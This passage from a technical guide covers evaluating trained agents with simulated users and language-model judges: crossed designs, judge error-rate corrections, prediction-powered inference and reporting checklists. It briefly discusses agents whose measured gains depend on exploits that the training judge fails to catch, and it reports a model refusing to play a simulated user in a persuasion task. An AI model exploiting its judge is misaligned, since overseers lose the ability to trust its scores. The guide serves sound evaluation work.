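With 100 bad responses, the margin of error on the correlation is roughly 0.2 either way, which is enough to show that the judges share errors but not precisely how many. Reporting that the test judge caught 24 of the training judge's 40 false acceptances also helps, because the correlation alone can mislead when one judge is stricter than the other. Here, ρ would have been only 0.61 even if the training judge had also made all 20 of the test judge's errors.

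People should then reread the 16 responses that both judges accepted and the labellers rejected, checking any calculations and sources, because the judges may be right about some of them. If 6 of the 16 are good, removing them lowers the correlation from 0.41 to 0.31. The remaining 10 are the most valuable in the sample because they may reveal an exploit that neither judge's score would expose.

Rereading only those 16 would bias the estimate toward independence, because every correction would remove a shared error. The reviewers should also recheck some responses that only one judge accepted and some that both rejected, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

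## Designing and reporting an evaluation across users and judges

Once a developer has a second simulated user and an independent test judge, they have to decide which combinations to run, how many times, and what to claim from the results. It helps to settle the claim first, because different claims need different evidence. A developer may want to say that an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time, that training improved it by 20 points, or that it is better than another agent.

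### Scores, gains and rankings

A new judge can change every score without changing the order of the agents. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a report, replaced its GPT judge with Gemini models. The overall scores of six agents rose by 13.2 to 16.9 points, but their ranks stayed the same. A single score therefore meant little without the judge's name. Because the increases differed, the gap between two of the agents could also have changed by as much as 3.7 points.

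Rankings are easier to reproduce when the agents differ widely in performance. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 25 agents and ranked them almost as a rule-based reward did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.93 when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user. But when two agents were nearly equal, the judge preferred the one with the lower reward 11.6 to 50.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval), compared with roughly 1 per cent when they were far apart. A developer choosing between two closely matched versions of an agent therefore can't rely on the overall correlation of 0.94.

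A gain from training is also a comparison between two agents, so a judge's leniency cancels out only if it is equal for both.

### Filling every cell

The developer should keep at least one user model and one judge out of training altogether. This includes not using that judge to pick the best checkpoint or filter the training data, since its errors could then influence the agent.

The untrained and trained agents then talk to every simulated user, and every judge scores every conversation. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*, and each combination of agent, user and judge is a cell. With 100 tasks and three runs of each, two agents and two users require 1,200 conversations, and two judges produce 2,400 verdicts. Adding a third judge would require only 1,200 more verdicts, while adding a third user would require 600 new conversations and verdicts on them.

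An evaluation shouldn't use a model to test itself. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents handle people's emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users, and each gave its own model higher scores.

Conversations in which the simulated user refuses its role don't measure the agent's performance and need separate treatment. In tests by Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task. The software recorded a reward of 0 for each refusal, so the untrained agent scored 0.00, compared with 57.54 when GPT-5.6 played the user.

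Faulty software can also make a judge appear more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that replaced a judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the judge's measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the optimiser kept the broken prompt.

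Developers should count refusals and unreadable verdicts for each combination of simulated user and judge. Dropping them can inflate the agent's score, because a simulated user may break off mostly when the agent does badly. It's better to report two scores, one that excludes these conversations and one that counts them as failures.

### Reading the table

These are invented success rates for an agent before and after training.

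| User | Judge | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training user | Training judge | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Training user | Second judge | 46 | 58 | +12 |
| Second user | Training judge | 44 | 54 | +10 |
| Second user | Second judge | 42 | 40 | −2 |

A *main effect* is the average change in score from replacing the agent, the user or the judge. The four scores with the training user average 56 and the four with the second user average 45, so switching to the second user lowers scores by 11 points on average. Switching to the second judge lowers them by 8 points. The trained agent averages 55.5 and the untrained one 45.5, so the main effect of training is 10 points.

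An *interaction* means that the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. Training raises the score by an average of 16 points with the training user and 4 with the second user, so the agent and the user interact by 12 points. For the two judges, the gains are 15 and 5 points, an interaction of 10. These interactions count against a claim about training, but the main effects of user and judge would not, because they lower both agents' scores.

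The ranking reverses in the last row, where the trained agent is 2 points behind. An average over all four rows hides this. The last row gives the fairest estimate of the gain because it is the only one in which neither the user nor the judge was used to train the agent.

If each score comes from 300 independent conversations, the −2-point change has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is not evidence that training did harm. But the fall from +20 to −2 has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The developer can conclude that most of the measured gain depended on the training user and judge, and that no gain is detectable without them.

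### Why more runs don't remove the bias

Suppose an agent succeeds 75 per cent of the time with a simulated user but would succeed 65 per cent of the time with people. With 50 simulated conversations, the 95 per cent interval runs from 63 to 87 per cent, which is wide enough to include the rate with people. With 1,000 conversations it runs from 72 to 78 per cent, and with 10,000 from 74 to 76. Adding conversations gives a more precise estimate of success with the simulated user, but doesn't bring that estimate closer to the rate with people.

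Random error and bias behave differently because averaging affects only what varies between the runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the variation in scores into parts due to the system, the test item, the judge and repeated runs. With a similar part for the simulated user, and leaving out the more complicated interactions, the error in comparing agents is roughly:

error variance = (agent × user) ÷ users + (agent × judge) ÷ judges + (agent × task) ÷ tasks + (run-to-run) ÷ conversations

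Each term in brackets is a variance. "Agent × judge" measures how much judges differ in which agents they favour, and only adding judges reduces it. Suppose its standard deviation is 4 points, the run-to-run standard deviation is 45 points, and the other terms are negligible. The standard error is then 4.0 points with one judge and 10,000 conversations, but 3.2 points with two judges and only 1,000 conversations.

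In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between prompts were the largest source of variation in individual scores on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Once scores were averaged over the benchmark, differences between judges made up more than 94 per cent of the remaining variance, so averaging over more prompts could do little to reduce it. Part of the variance between judges would cancel in a comparison of two agents.

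*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing agents, compares the effect of repeating an evaluation with the effect of changing the judge. Two repetitions of the whole evaluation ranked 16 agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988. The rankings with GPT-5.5 as the judge had a correlation of 0.744 with those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.700 with those from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison of judges used a smaller set of responses, so noise may explain some of the lower agreement. The judges disagreed mostly about whole sessions. The correlations were above 0.9 for how well an agent suited the individual user.

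Repeated runs are still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three because a single run can't show how much scores vary between runs. Suppose the trained agent's 54 in the third row of the invented table is the average of 52, 54 and 56. The standard deviation between runs is 2 points, so the standard error of the average is about 1.2. The same agent scored 70 with the training user, and that 16-point difference is far too large to be run-to-run noise. But the standard error covers only repeated runs of the same tasks. To generalise to other tasks, the developer should resample the tasks, keeping both agents' results on each task together.

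Two judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends treating the choice of model and scoring method as fixed and reporting how the result changes across those choices. An evaluation with two judges would therefore report each judge's results separately instead of putting an error bar on their average.

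### Which tasks people should do

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. This set should cover every domain and include easier and harder tasks, and the report should state whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. They warn that agreement between several simulators can't replace this check. The *EIBench* results support this warning. When self-scored models were excluded, the rankings from its two simulated users correlated at 0.93 with each other but only at 0.82 and 0.70 with the ranking from human judgments.

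The developer should choose tasks at random within each domain and difficulty level, and measure difficulty with separate runs. If the sample's mix of levels differs from the benchmark's, the developer should reweight the levels. A claim about training requires people to talk to both the untrained and the trained agent.

### Correcting for known error rates

If people have measured a judge's error rates, the developer can rearrange the earlier formula for measured accuracy. With *f* as the false positive rate and *n* as the false negative rate:

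true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *n*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose a judge's score for an agent rises from 50 to 70 per cent during training. Before training, the judge accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 10 per cent of right ones, so the agent's true accuracy was (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 50 per cent. Applying the same error rates to the trained agent gives 75 per cent, a gain of 25 points, compared with 20 in the uncorrected scores. But suppose people check the trained agent's answers and find that the judge now accepts 40 per cent of wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of right ones. The true accuracy is then (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55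 = 54.5 per cent, a gain of 4.5 points, so correcting with the old rates would have been less accurate than using the uncorrected scores.

Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, whose false positive rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent when it judged stronger models. This result compares different models rather than stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

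Lee and colleagues' interval also accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is:

√(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *N* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *W* + *p*² × *n*(1 − *n*) ÷ *R*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *n*)

Here *s* is the judge's score on *N* answers, *p* is the corrected accuracy, and *W* and *R* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people checked. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 checked answers of each kind, the example gives 54.5 per cent, plus or minus 10.4 points.

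That is less precise than using human labels alone. Averaging people's labels for a random sample of 200 answers would give a margin of 6.9 points. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal error rates must be right at least 85 per cent of the time to improve on the same number of human labels alone, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

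Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can increase the error when those rates vary. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3, which made the wrong ranking look conclusive.

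The judge's value of 1 − *f* − *n* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident error, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. This judge was unusually poor, though it did better on maths questions. There the two models differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. When the rates are this uncertain or differ between agents, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

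The formula corrects only the verdicts on a given set of conversations, so it can't make up for an unrealistic simulated user.

### Correcting with a paired human sample

To correct for differences between the simulated user and real people, the developer needs both to attempt some of the same tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in 75 per cent of 1,000 simulated conversations. The agent also serves both the simulated user and a person on each of 100 further tasks, drawn at random from the same pool.

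| | Person succeeds | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user succeeds | 57 | 18 |
| Simulated user fails | 8 | 17 |

People succeed on 65 of these tasks and the simulated user on 75, so the success rate with people is 10 points lower. The corrected estimate is 75 − 10 = 65 per cent.

Its margin of error combines two sources. Scoring each paired task as −1 if only the simulated user succeeded, +1 if only the person did and 0 otherwise gives an average of −0.10. The average of the squared values is 0.26, so the variance is 0.26 − 0.10² = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The variance of the simulated results is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing each variance by its number of tasks gives the interval:

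65% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100 + 0.1875 ÷ 1,000) = 65% ± 10.2 points

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, a method for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). Here, the simulated outcomes are the predictions. The method is valid even when the predictions are poor, because the paired sample measures their average error. But poor predictions make the interval wide, and more simulation barely narrows it. With 100,000 simulated conversations, the margin would still be 9.8 points.

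The 100 human outcomes alone give 65 per cent plus or minus 9.3 points, so adding the simulated conversations made this estimate slightly less precise. They would improve it only if the correlation between simulated and human outcomes on the same task exceeded about 0.5, and here it is 0.40. If the simulated and human outcomes had disagreed on only 10 tasks, with the simulated user succeeding on all of them, the standard deviation would have been 0.3 and the margin 6.5 points. Matching that margin with human outcomes alone would take about 210 tasks.

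*PPI++* (2023) avoids the loss of precision by choosing how much weight to give the simulation:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the large set − simulated average on the paired tasks)

A λ of 0 ignores the simulation, and a λ of 1 gives the estimate above. The best value in this example is about 0.4, which lowers the margin to 8.6 points. Adding about 17 human conversations would have the same effect, so the simulation now helps the developer slightly instead of hurting. PPI++ also did better than the error-rate correction in Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead, although by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

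Planning the size of the human sample is worthwhile because the required number of tasks is larger than people tend to expect. To reach a margin of 5 points, the basic paired method would need about 540 paired tasks, or 190 if the standard deviation were 0.3. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for this calculation, and warns that treating predictions as real labels underestimates the required sample. Gains between agents are even harder to measure. If each agent's corrected score has a margin of 10.2 points and the errors are independent, the gain has a margin of 14.4 points, so a true improvement of 10 points could easily go undetected.

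The correction also requires paired data that was not used to fit the predictor. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the same data is used for both, the predictor's errors look too small and the interval is too narrow. A developer who has tuned the simulated user's prompt on those 100 tasks therefore needs another 100 to correct the score. The result applies only to people like those who took part.

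### A judge that agreed on 15 items

Wahi encountered the same problem when tuning a judge to rate the code quality of software directories from 1 to 5. Wahi adjusted the prompt until the judge's ratings matched the reference on 80 per cent of a 15-item tuning set, but the same prompt matched on only 51.9 per cent of all 54 items. If the judge repeated its earlier ratings on the tuning items, it matched on 12 of those 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

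Luck and selection can easily produce such a gap. A judge that agrees 52 per cent of the time has about a 2.5 per cent chance of matching at least 12 of 15 items. A developer who tried 20 unrelated prompts, each with that agreement rate, would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that did so.

The labels may also explain some of the drop. Senior engineers rated only the 15 tuning items. The other 39 were labelled by a language model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. The 51.9 per cent therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, and agreement with people on new items is unknown.

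Wahi's rewrites of the scoring criteria didn't improve agreement on the full set, but asking the judge for its reasons before the score raised agreement from 23 items to 28. Zhang and colleagues' judges were mostly more accurate when they gave the verdict first, so the order also needs testing with each judge. A developer should tune the judge on one set of human labels and measure agreement once on a separate set. Even with 100 new items, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

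### What a report must disclose

Fiedler's checklist and Gupta and Joshi's protocol cover most of what a reader needs to know about a judge or verifier. For an agent trained or tested with simulated users, a report should include:

- whether the claim is about a score, a gain or a ranking, and which users it is meant to cover
- the model, version, prompt and sampling temperature of every simulated user and judge, and which of them influenced training
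- the untrained and trained agents' scores in every cell, including any in which the ranking reverses
- the number of tasks and runs, and whether each interval covers new runs, new tasks or uncertainty in human labels
- the judge's false positive and false negative rates on each agent's own outputs, with the number of human labels behind them
- the raw score beside any corrected one, with the method of correction
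- who the human participants were, how the developer chose their tasks, and whether the main conclusion held with them
- how many conversations ended in a refusal or an unreadable verdict, and how these counted
- which data the developer used to tune the simulated user or judge, and the results on data kept separate
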